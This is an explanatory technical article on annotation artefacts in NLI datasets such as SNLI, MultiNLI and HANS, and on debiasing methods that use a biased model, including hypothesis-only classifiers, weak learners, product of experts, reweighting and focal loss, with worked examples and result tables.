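# Adversarial ensembles and adversarial filtering for debiasing natural language inference models

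## Biased inference datasets and three uses of a biased model

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the label is neutral. Researchers use the task to measure how well a system handles meaning, assuming that the right label depends on both sentences. In 2018, three groups independently showed that this assumption fails for a large share of the examples in the most popular NLI data. A hypothesis-only classifier, which predicts the label without access to the premise, does far better than chance because the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues in them. A dataset bias is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a reason for it. Researchers also call it an artefact or a spurious correlation.

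Models trained on such data pick up the clues. In one family of remedies, researchers build a biased model that relies on the clues by design, then use its predictions to guide the training of the main model, the NLI system they want to improve. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2022. They used encoder models such as InferSent, a recurrent network, and BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained transformers that are tiny by current standards.

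### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The corpus pairs it with three hypotheses, which run roughly as follows:

- Entailment: the loading dock has three or more people on it.
- Neutral: the woman sells the sticks in order to support her family.
- Contradiction: the woman does not accept any money for the sticks.

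Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) recruited about 2,500 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to build the corpus described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker received the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, with 10,000 reserved for development and 10,000 for testing. The labels are sound, since four further workers relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those cases.

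SNLI's premises all describe visible scenes. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to cover more varied English. Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone calls. As with SNLI, annotators wrote one sentence for each premise that was definitely correct, one that was possibly correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The test data have a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

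The debate about debiasing depends on the distinction between in-distribution test data, which come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution test data, which come from another source. MultiNLI's mismatched half is out-of-distribution in genre, but the same pool of workers wrote its hypotheses to much the same prompts. After training on MultiNLI, ESIM, a strong recurrent model of the time, reached 72.3% accuracy on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half. The same model scored 60.7% on SNLI, where an ESIM trained on SNLI reached 86.7%. An independently collected dataset is therefore a much harder test than a new genre within the same collection effort.

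### Where the clues come from

SNLI workers had to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory sentence for each caption, and they needed quick ways to do it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred these shortcuts from word statistics. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog") and exact numbers with vague ones. For neutral, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective that the caption does not support. For contradiction, they negated something or named an incompatible activity, such as sleeping, which is incompatible with most activities shown in photographs. The instructions probably made this worse. SNLI's worked example, about two dogs running through a field, gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words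 most strongly tied to entailment in the finished corpus.

Some of these clues always appear with the same label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports that "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, all in examples labeled contradiction. But Gururangan and colleagues also point out that even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the bias consists of many small habits, and banning a short list of words would not remove it.

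The workers' habits also affected the length of their hypotheses. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median of 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), since adding a purpose takes more words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Some workers evidently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption that served as the premise, since every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory pairs.

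Unlike the other clues, a model can exploit this overlap clue only if it sees both the premise and the hypothesis, so there is no particular reason to expect a remedy aimed at hypothesis-only clues to reduce the model's reliance on it.

The writing task itself seems to produce biased hypotheses, not just hurried, underpaid crowd workers, and replacing those workers with language models does not remove the bias. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b, and the models wrote more biased hypotheses than people had. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT scored 86% to 96% on the models' hypotheses, against 72% on SNLI, and "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on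 GPT-4's, which suggests that people and models take similar shortcuts.

### What a hypothesis-only classifier achieves

The three 2018 papers used different classifiers. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) used Naive Bayes over single words. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that works from words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used InferSent with its premise side removed. Each paper's baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most frequent label.

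| Source | Classifier | Test data | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes | SNLI | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | InferSent | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Román Jaimes | ELECTRA-small | SNLI | 61.6% | 33.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | MultiNLI, matched | 53.9% | 35.4% |
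| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | MultiNLI, mismatched | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes | SICK | 56.7% | 56.7% |

The 2025 replication used ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained transformer, which scored 89.4% when given both the premise and the hypothesis. With the hypothesis alone, it scored lower than two older and simpler classifiers, so hypothesis-only scores depend on the classifier as well as the dataset. The best score any hypothesis-only classifier has reached is a lower bound on how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone.

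On MultiNLI the bias is smaller but almost as strong in the mismatched genres as in the matched ones, as one would expect if it comes from the writing task. SICK, an older corpus that also draws on photograph captions, shows no such bias. Its creators derived the sentences using hand-made rules instead of asking people to write sentences for a given label. Poliak and colleagues surveyed ten datasets and found hypothesis-only accuracy above the baseline in six, with the largest relative gains where people had written the hypotheses. This is only a tendency, because their classifier also reached 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4% on a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from annotations of semantic roles.

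None of this proves that a model given both sentences relies on the clues. Tsuchiya tested this more directly by taking two ordinary NLI models trained on SNLI and replacing every word of the test premises with a placeholder for unknown words. If the models needed the premise, their accuracy should have fallen to about a third. It fell only to 54.1% and 48.6%, so a good part of what they had learned did not depend on the premise.

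Poliak and colleagues urged dataset builders to report a hypothesis-only baseline, and some now do. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models given only the hypothesis, and concludes that simple artefacts are absent. That conclusion is somewhat premature, because a model that answers "neutral" nearly every time when it has no premise would also get a low F1. Training a classifier on the dataset's own hypotheses would be a better test.

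### SNLI-hard and HANS

An in-distribution test will not expose a model that relies on dataset bias, because the same clues also predict the labels in the test data. Researchers therefore built challenge sets, which are test sets on which a model that relies on a bias fails. Two of them appear throughout the debiasing literature.

Gururangan and colleagues built SNLI-hard from the SNLI test items that their fastText classifier got wrong when given only the hypothesis, about a third of the test set. Three leading models of the time scored 84.7% to 86.5% on the full test set, 92.4% to 93.4% on the remaining easy items, and 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard ones. Tsuchiya made a similar split with Naive Bayes and found a similar gap. The gap shows that a model does much worse where the obvious clues point to the wrong label. A change of subject matter cannot explain it, because the premises, style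 and authors are the same.

SNLI-hard cannot show that a model is free of bias. The set is hard relative to one shallow classifier, fastText, and subtler clues may remain in it. It also contains a new clue, because the label fastText chose is wrong on every item. A model that learned only to reject that label and guessed between the other two would score about 50% without using the premise. This makes SNLI-hard an awkward test for methods that train a model to disagree with a biased one. Because its items come from SNLI, a gain on SNLI-hard is also no evidence about performance on other datasets.

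HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether models rely on word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Training on MultiNLI would encourage this assumption, since 2,158 of its training examples fit it and 261 contradict it. HANS has 30,000 pairs made from templates, all with complete overlap, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS also covers two narrower versions of the assumption, in which the hypothesis is a contiguous string of words from the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it.

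McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. All four labelled nearly every entailed pair correctly, but most accuracies on the non-entailed half were below 10%. Guessing would give 50%, because HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label. BERT scored 0% on the non-entailed pairs that swap subject and object.

A result like that identifies a specific fault unusually clearly, but it is a much weaker measure of general understanding. The sentences are artificial and draw on a small vocabulary of judges, actors and doctors. A model can also improve on the half where overlap is misleading simply by predicting entailment less often, so the two halves need to be reported separately. HANS barely tests for hypothesis-only bias, and a model could lose all of that bias and still fail on HANS.

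### Three uses of a biased model

The mildest use keeps every training example but reduces the influence of those the biased model already solves. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives the example of the premise "A person is sleeping". A hypothesis-only classifier confidently labels "Nobody is sleeping" a contradiction, so the main model has little need to compare the two sentences. "Someone is resting" does require the comparison and should count for more. Researchers adjust each example's influence by changing the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, either with explicit weights or by combining the two models' probabilities. They discard the biased model after training. The method acts only on the main model's predictions, so its internal representations may still encode the clues the biased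 model relies on.

Adversarial training targets bias in the sentence representations themselves. An InferSent-style NLI model has an encoder that turns each sentence into a vector and a classifier that predicts the label from the two vectors. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) added a second classifier, the adversary, that sees only the hypothesis vector. The adversary learns to predict the label, while gradient reversal updates the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse. The biased model therefore shares the encoder and changes with it during training, rather than being fixed beforehand. In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) extended this method to use up to 20 adversaries at once.

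The bluntest option is to delete the examples that are too easy to predict and train the main model on the rest. AFLite, the standard algorithm for this, removes them over many rounds using many simple classifiers. Gururangan and colleagues had already expressed doubts about deletion in 2018. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, replacing the old bias with a new one. Easy examples also contain real knowledge. The word "animal" may hint at entailment, but a model still has to learn that a dog is an animal. They thought it better to balance the clues across the labels than to eliminate them.

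"Adversarial" in this literature refers to a classifier that researchers use during training or while selecting data. Elsewhere in machine learning, it usually refers to an attack on a finished model's input, such as a typo, paraphrase or distracting sentence that changes the model's prediction but not the right answer. Stacey and colleagues rightly distinguish the two, since a model that ignores hypothesis-only clues may still misclassify an example because of a misspelling. In a third usage, found in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), the adversary is a person who keeps writing hypotheses for a given premise and label until a model gets one wrong or the attempts run out. A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 31.1% on the resulting test data, slightly below chance.

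## Building the biased model

When researchers down-weight the examples a biased model solves, the choice of examples depends on what that model has learned. If it misses part of the bias, the main model still learns that part. If it has learned more than the bias, researchers also down-weight sound examples. They therefore want a biased model that captures the bias and little else, so they limit either its input or how much it can learn.

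### When researchers know the bias

A hypothesis-only classifier is the natural choice for capturing clues in the hypothesis. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, attached one to the main model as an extra branch. The branch was a small network with hidden layers of 768, 384 and 192 units for BERT, and two layers of 512 for InferSent. Training the branch and the main model together avoids a separate training run. But if they share a sentence encoder and the branch's errors update it, the encoder learns to represent the clues it should ignore. The paper therefore kept the branch's own loss from updating any shared part. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, avoided the problem by training the biased model first and then freezing it.

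Hiding the premise does not isolate overlap bias, so both groups reduced each sentence pair to a few numbers describing the overlap and trained a tiny classifier on those numbers alone.

| | Clark and colleagues (2019) | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All hypothesis words occur in the premise | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise | Yes | Yes, if contiguous |
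| Hypothesis is a subtree of the premise's parse | Not used | Yes |
| Amount of overlap | Percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise | Shared tokens divided by premise tokens |
| Similarity of meaning | Average and maximum of the smallest distances between premise and hypothesis words, using fastText vectors | Minimum, mean and maximum cosine similarity, using BERT's token representations |
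| Classifier | Linear | Two hidden layers of 6 units |

These features are meant to separate entailment from the other two labels, not neutral from contradiction. Clark and colleagues made their classifier assign equal probability to neutral and contradiction. They also reweighted the training data so that entailment counted as much as the other two labels combined, because the classifier would otherwise learn that entailment is the rarer answer. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave neutral and contradiction the same weight in their classifier's loss.

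The first three rows of the table list the assumptions that HANS was built to test. A gain on HANS therefore shows only that a method can remove a bias someone has already described precisely. A reading-comprehension experiment by Clark and colleagues (2019) suggests how much knowing the bias precisely can help. Their test set adds a distracting sentence to each passage, and their biased model picks out sentences that share words with the question. The distractors never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. When the researchers excluded pronouns and numbers from the biased model's matching, the main model's best F1 score on one version of the test rose from 48.3 to 51.8.

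A biased model built this way also covers only the bias its designers had in mind. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only biased model, BERT scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly less than the 61.9% it scored with ordinary training. To tackle both the hypothesis-only bias and the overlap bias that HANS tests, they trained a separate biased model for each. They decided against training one classifier on the combined features because it could learn relations between the clues.

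### When researchers do not know the bias

Finding the biases in a dataset is slow, and nobody can be sure they have found them all. In 2020, three groups proposed biased models that need no description of the bias. All three groups assumed that the clues are easier to learn than the task, so a model that has learned only a little, called a weak learner, has learned mostly clues.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, made their model weak by training it on little data. They first tested the assumption by adding an artificial clue to MultiNLI. They added a digit to 30% of the hypotheses, and it matched the label's code in 60% to 90% of those cases, depending on the version of the dataset. Early in training, BERT reached 100% accuracy on test examples with the right digit and fell to almost 0% on those with a wrong one.

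An early checkpoint of the main model could therefore serve as the biased model, except that its probabilities are barely above chance. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its chosen labels a probability of about 40%. Three passes over 2,000 examples produced a much more confident model, and this became the recipe for MultiNLI: a copy of BERT-base, 2,000 random training examples and three epochs (full passes over the data). Utama and colleagues tried one to five epochs and 500 to 2,000 examples, looking for a combination that met two conditions:

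- The model labels 60% to 70% of the unseen training examples correctly.
- More than 90% of its predictions have a probability above 0.9.

On Quora Question Pairs, an easier paraphrase dataset, 500 examples and four epochs were enough. Neither condition requires a challenge set, which makes this the least demanding of the three methods. It is also fairly stable, with accuracy on MultiNLI's development set ranging from 61% to 65% across ten random seeds. The researchers did see one run learn nothing and stay at 33%, but such a failure is easy to spot.

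Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the biased model's size instead. Their weak learner, TinyBERT, had two layers, hidden vectors of 128 numbers and 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million parameters for the main model, BERT-base. They trained TinyBERT on all of the main model's data for three epochs, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00003, and then froze it. It scored 67% on MultiNLI, against 84% for BERT-base. On HANS it labelled 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the others, so it relied almost entirely on the overlap assumption. BERT-base with ordinary training labelled 26.7% of the non-entailed pairs correctly.

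*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) trained the main model jointly with a small model that had at most half as many parameters. The training loss is the error of the two models' combined prediction plus 0.2 times the small model's own error. The second term slightly favors using the small model wherever a simple pattern is enough, which leaves the main model to learn the more complex patterns.

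A mild preference does not stop the main model from learning the clues too. Clark and colleagues therefore pushed the two models towards conditional independence, which means that for examples with the same label, one model's features carry no information about the other's. If *a* and *b* are the two sets of features and *y* is the label, then

P(y | a, b) ∝ P(a | y) × P(b | y) × P(y) ∝ P(y | a) × P(y | b) / P(y)

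The first step holds only under conditional independence, and the second is Bayes' rule. The researchers combined the models' predictions this way and refitted each model's final classifier on every batch, so that each predicts the label as well as it can from its own features. If both models encode the same clue, the ensemble counts it twice. With two equally likely labels, a clue that makes one of them 90% likely would raise the combined prediction to almost 99%. The loss penalizes this overconfidence, so training tends to remove the clue from one of the two models.

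This is the most elaborate of the three methods. The refitting requires batches of at least 256 examples with every label well represented. Clark and colleagues also chose the weight of 0.2 using development examples from the same source as their out-of-distribution tests, so the method relied on some information about the bias. However, they used the same weight for every task.

### What a weak learner learns

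The planted digit is a very easy clue, so it gives only limited support to the weak-learner assumption. Sanh and colleagues found better evidence by hand-sorting 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. TinyBERT had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. In one, the premise describes Jon standing in silence, and TinyBERT predicted contradiction even though the hypothesis, "Jon didn't say anything", follows from it. TinyBERT had predicted entailment for another 51%, and in most of those the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. The researchers also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often came with a contradiction prediction, so a weak learner can pick up clues that nobody listed in advance.

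Debiasing methods down-weight the examples a weak learner gets right, and we can't learn much about those examples from its mistakes. Many of them are sound. If the premise is "The shop is open" and the hypothesis is "The shop is not open", a weak learner will probably predict contradiction because of the "not", which is the right reason here. *IBADR* (2023), a method that generates less biased training examples, measures an example's bias by the probability a weak learner gives to the correct label, so it would count this sound example as heavily biased.

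Clark and colleagues (2020) acknowledged a version of this problem. A simple pattern may be a legitimate way to rule out answers, since anyone can tell from the words "how many" that a question needs a number. They also accepted that some biases may not be simple, but expected models to be less prone to learning those.

There is also direct evidence that weak learners learn more than the familiar clues. Utama and colleagues split MultiNLI's development set by whether a hypothesis-only model got each example right. Their weak learners scored 72% to 77% on the examples it got right and 48% to 50% on the rest, where a copy of that model would have scored zero. When they split the set using a word-overlap model instead, the scores were 79% to 85% and 56% to 59%. The weak learners relied on both biases but had also learned something else, and accuracy figures can't show whether that was other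 clues or real inference.

The danger grows with the strength of the biased model. Sanh and colleagues tried biased models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. Up to a point, a larger one improved the main model's performance on HANS. With the largest, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS, but only 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. The biased model had learned so much of the task that the main model received little training signal to learn it.

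Clark and colleagues (2020) ran into the same problem when they trained their small models alone and froze them, as their 2019 method requires. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. This is consistent with the success of TinyBERT, which has about 4% of the main model's parameters, because Clark and colleagues had picked small models that are larger than TinyBERT and perform well by themselves. Joint training made these models usable, but it still depended on a difference in capacity. When they used the same architecture for both models, the results were often worse than with no debiasing, and the model meant to be biased often matched or beat the main one on in-distribution data.

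So the weak-learner assumption holds within a range that depends on the dataset. Recent work still relies on it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) used TinyBERT to divide the training data and treated every example it misclassified as going against the bias. If their TinyBERT did about as well on MultiNLI as the one Sanh and colleagues trained, that group would contain about a third of the dataset, probably including many examples that are just difficult or mislabelled. Korakakis and colleagues complain that auxiliary models require extra computation and tuning and can destabilise training, but their method still needs one.

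### When the biased model is too confident

Most debiasing methods use the biased model's probabilities, not just its chosen labels. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. The weak learners of Utama and colleagues are badly calibrated by design. More than 90% of their predictions have a probability above 0.9. A calibrated model with such predictions would be right at least 81% of the time, but these models had to be right only 60% to 70% of the time.

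They wanted the biased model to be overconfident because an underconfident one hardly distinguishes between examples. In one of the methods they used, each example's weight is one minus the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. If the biased model gives 40% to its chosen label and 30% to each of the others, an example it gets right has a weight of 0.6 and one it gets wrong has a weight of 0.7. If it gives 96% to its chosen label and 2% to each of the others, the weights are 0.04 and 0.98.

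Too much confidence causes a different problem, which is easiest to see in a product of experts, where the main model trains through the normalised product of its own and the biased model's probabilities. Suppose a clue comes with contradiction 70% of the time and with each other label 15% of the time, and that nothing else in these examples helps to predict the label. The product should then come out at 70%, 15% and 15%. What the main model learns depends on what the biased model contributes:

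| Biased model's probabilities (contradiction, neutral, entailment) | What the main model must contribute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 64%, 18%, 18% | It still relies on the clue |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 33%, 33%, 33% | It ignores the clue |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 2%, 49%, 49% | It treats the clue as evidence against contradiction |

In the last row, debiasing has replaced one bias with its opposite. A challenge set such as SNLI-hard could even reward that.

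Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved that inaccurate probabilities from the biased model can harm debiasing, and found that existing biased models did produce them. They added a calibration step between training the biased model and training the main one. On NLI and fact verification, this three-stage procedure consistently gave higher out-of-distribution accuracy than the usual two stages. This finding is hard to reconcile with deliberately making the biased model overconfident. Utama and colleagues had a good reason to reject their early checkpoint, but it was underconfident, so its failure does not show that an overconfident model is better than a calibrated one.

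Calibration on average may not be enough either. Clark and colleagues (2019) built a version of MultiNLI in which the first token of the hypothesis matched the label 90% of the time in four-fifths of the examples and was random in the rest. A marker at the end of the hypothesis showed which group each example belonged to. Their biased model saw only the first token, so at best it could give the matching label a probability of about 79% in every example. That is correct on average but much too confident for the random fifth. The main model could see the marker and learned to cancel out this error. In the random group, it gave the label suggested by the token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

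A biased model can also be overconfident because it tends to be surer about examples it has already seen in training. Utama and colleagues reduced this risk by applying their weak learner only to examples outside the 2,000 it was trained on. TinyBERT was trained on the same examples it later scored, though it probably had too few parameters to memorise many of them. In their 2019 paper, Clark and colleagues advised guarding against overfitting, but thought most biased models were too simple for it to matter.

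### Discovering the bias first

A weak learner assigns each example a probability but doesn't describe the clue behind it, so researchers cannot easily check whether the clue is really a bias. More recent methods try to describe the clues automatically. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that word overlap was the most prominent biased feature its automatic search found for NLI. This result is a useful check on the search, but McCoy and colleagues had identified the same bias six years earlier.

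Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, also tested whether trained models use the clues. In their pipeline, a language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short expression that is true or false for any sentence pair. The pipeline runs these expressions to find exactly where each pattern occurs. It keeps the patterns whose association with a label is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and remains significant on a separate part of the data. From 5,000 MultiNLI training examples, it produced ten patterns, including three kinds of word overlap for entailment, negation in the hypothesis for contradiction, and hypothesis length for neutral.

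The next step tests whether the trained model relies on a pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava use the pattern's own expression to confirm that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, to check the label. They conclude that the trained model relies on the pattern if removing it reliably lowers the model's probability for the associated label. The rewriting seems good enough for this purpose, since the label was unchanged in 94 of the 100 accepted rewrites they audited.

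BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplies the odds of its associated label by ten. The main model may not use a clue that is strong in the dataset, and a biased model designed for BERT may target the wrong patterns in RoBERTa.

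Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on two sentiment datasets, where the words most strongly tied to a label are legitimate evidence for it. They found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns the test could examine, and take this as a sign that the test distinguishes biases from legitimate evidence. The result supports this less than it seems to, because a review usually contains several words that express the same opinion, and the others could make up for the one removed.

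Training BERT in a product of experts with a shallow biased model built on automatically extracted MultiNLI patterns raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%, and a reweighting step brought it to 65.0%. The improvement is large partly because the starting point was low. Clark and colleagues (2019) had taken BERT from 62.4% to 67.9% with hand-made overlap features. The comparison is rough, since the newer result also varied by more than four points across three random seeds. But the automatic patterns have yet to show an advantage over a short list of features written by people who knew the bias, and their main attraction is that they could be used on datasets where no such list exists.

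The method can find only biases that a true-or-false expression can capture, which excludes biases of topic or style. Patterns that occur together also disappear together in the rewrites, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributes. A richer description of the bias also does not guarantee a better biased model. On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared their patterns with ten single words chosen by a simple association statistic. With a product of experts, accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst was 69.3% using the single words and 66.0% using the discovered patterns.

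## Down-weighting the examples a biased model solves

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_m(y), where p_m(y) is the probability the main model gives to the correct label y. For every training example, a biased model gives its own probability for the correct label, p_b(y). In 2019 and 2020, several groups proposed ways to build the biased model's probabilities into the loss. These methods look similar, but they can lead the main model to treat the same clue quite differently.

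### Putting a weight on the loss

Clark and colleagues (2019) used the most obvious weight as a baseline:

loss = −(1 − p_b(y)) × log p_m(y)

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues added an exponent and called the result debiased focal loss, after an earlier loss from object detection that weights each example by the model's own confidence:

loss = −(1 − p_b(y))^γ × log p_m(y)

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives plain reweighting. Larger values down-weight biased examples more strongly. The default was γ = 2.

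Both formulas use only the biased model's probability for the correct label, not how it divides the rest. Clark and colleagues showed why this matters by starting each MultiNLI hypothesis with a token that named the correct label only 3% of the time. The biased model learned to reject the named label and split its probability between the other two, so it gave the correct label about 50% on nearly every example. The weights were therefore almost equal, and reweighting had little effect. On test data with random tokens, accuracy was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with a product of experts. Training on random tokens, which sets the ceiling, gave 78.9%.

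### Multiplying the probabilities

In a product of experts, the combined probability of label k is:

p̂(k) = p_b(k) × p_m(k) / Σ_j p_b(j) × p_m(j)

Researchers usually write this as softmax(log p_m + log p_b), where softmax exponentiates a list of scores and rescales the results. The loss is −log p̂(y).

The justification starts by splitting each example into its biased features, x_b, and everything else, x_r. Clark and colleagues assume that the two are conditionally independent given the label. Bayes' rule then gives the same formula as in their later mixed-capacity method:

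P(y | x_b, x_r) ∝ P(y | x_r) × P(y | x_b) / P(y)

The biased model supplies P(y | x_b). For the product to fit the training data, the main model has to supply the remaining factor, P(y | x_r), a prediction from everything except the bias. Researchers can't train a model for that factor directly because they usually can't remove the bias from a sentence pair and keep the rest. Clark and colleagues dropped P(y) because MultiNLI's three labels are about equally common. On an unbalanced dataset, dropping it would teach the main model to underrate the common labels.

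He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same loss by another route. They train a biased model, freeze it, and add the main model's logits (its raw scores before the softmax) to those of the biased model. The main model then learns whatever the biased model has left unexplained, which statisticians call the residual. Adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so with cross-entropy loss this method, DRiFt, is a product of experts. He and colleagues also rewrote the loss in a way that makes its effect easier to see:

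loss = −log p_m(y) + log Σ_k p_b(k) × p_m(k) + constant

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second grows the more the two models favour the same labels, which penalises the main model for agreeing with the biased one.

### A worked example

Suppose the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model, early in training, gives each label one third. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit shows how strongly one example affects it, and training raises the logit when the gradient is negative. For the correct label's logit, the gradient is p_m(y) − 1 in ordinary training and p̂(y) − 1 in a product of experts. Because the main model is uniform here, p̂ equals p_b.

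| Method | Weight if the label is contradiction | Gradient | Weight if the label is entailment | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | −0.67 | 1 | −0.67 |
| Product of experts | none | −0.10 | none | −0.95 |
| Reweighting | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.01 | −0.007 | 0.90 | −0.60 |

The entailment example has 9.5 times as much influence on training as the contradiction example under both reweighting and the product of experts, and about 90 times as much under focal loss.

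The product and reweighting treat the wrong labels differently. When the correct label is entailment, the product pushes down the contradiction logit, which the biased model wrongly favoured, with a gradient of 0.90 and the neutral logit with only 0.05. Reweighting pushes both down with a gradient of 0.32.

That difference adds up over many examples. Assume the biased model is well calibrated, so that among 100 examples with this clue, 90 are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailments. Assume too that the main model can find nothing else in these examples to go on. It will then settle on the following probabilities:

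| Method | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Reweighting | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Product of experts | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 9% | 45% | 45% |

Only the product of experts cancels the clue's effect. Reweighting leaves some of the effect in place, and focal loss overcorrects, so the main model learns to treat the clue as evidence against contradiction. The size of the overcorrection depends on how strong the clue is. For a clue that is right half the time, focal loss ends up at 31%, which nearly cancels the effect. The advantage of the product of experts also depends on the biased model being well calibrated, and many are not.

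### When the features are not independent

The derivation of the product fails if the rest of the example indicates when the bias is reliable. Clark and colleagues' synthetic dataset did this with a marker for unreliable tokens, and the main model learned to cancel out the biased model's mistakes. On test data with random tokens, it was 71.9% accurate, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training and 78.9% for training without the bias.

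Real sentences break the assumption because the same word can belong to both x_b and x_r. The word "not", for example, is both a clue to contradiction and part of what a sentence means. He and colleagues point out that the problem is the feature's relation to the label, and that deleting the feature may destroy the meaning. Training the main model in a product with the biased model gives it less signal for learning what "not" means on examples where the biased model already predicts the label.

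To relax the assumption, Clark and colleagues let the main model decide how far to trust the biased one on each example. They call this the learned-mixin:

p̂ = softmax(log p_m + g(x) × log p_b), with g(x) = softplus(w · h)

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer, w is a vector learned in training, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). Because softplus is always positive, the model cannot invert the biased prediction. If g is 1, the result is an ordinary product of experts, and if g is 0, the biased model has no effect. On the dataset with the marker, g fell to almost exactly 0 where the marker showed that the token was random and averaged 1.91 elsewhere. Accuracy rose to 75.8%.

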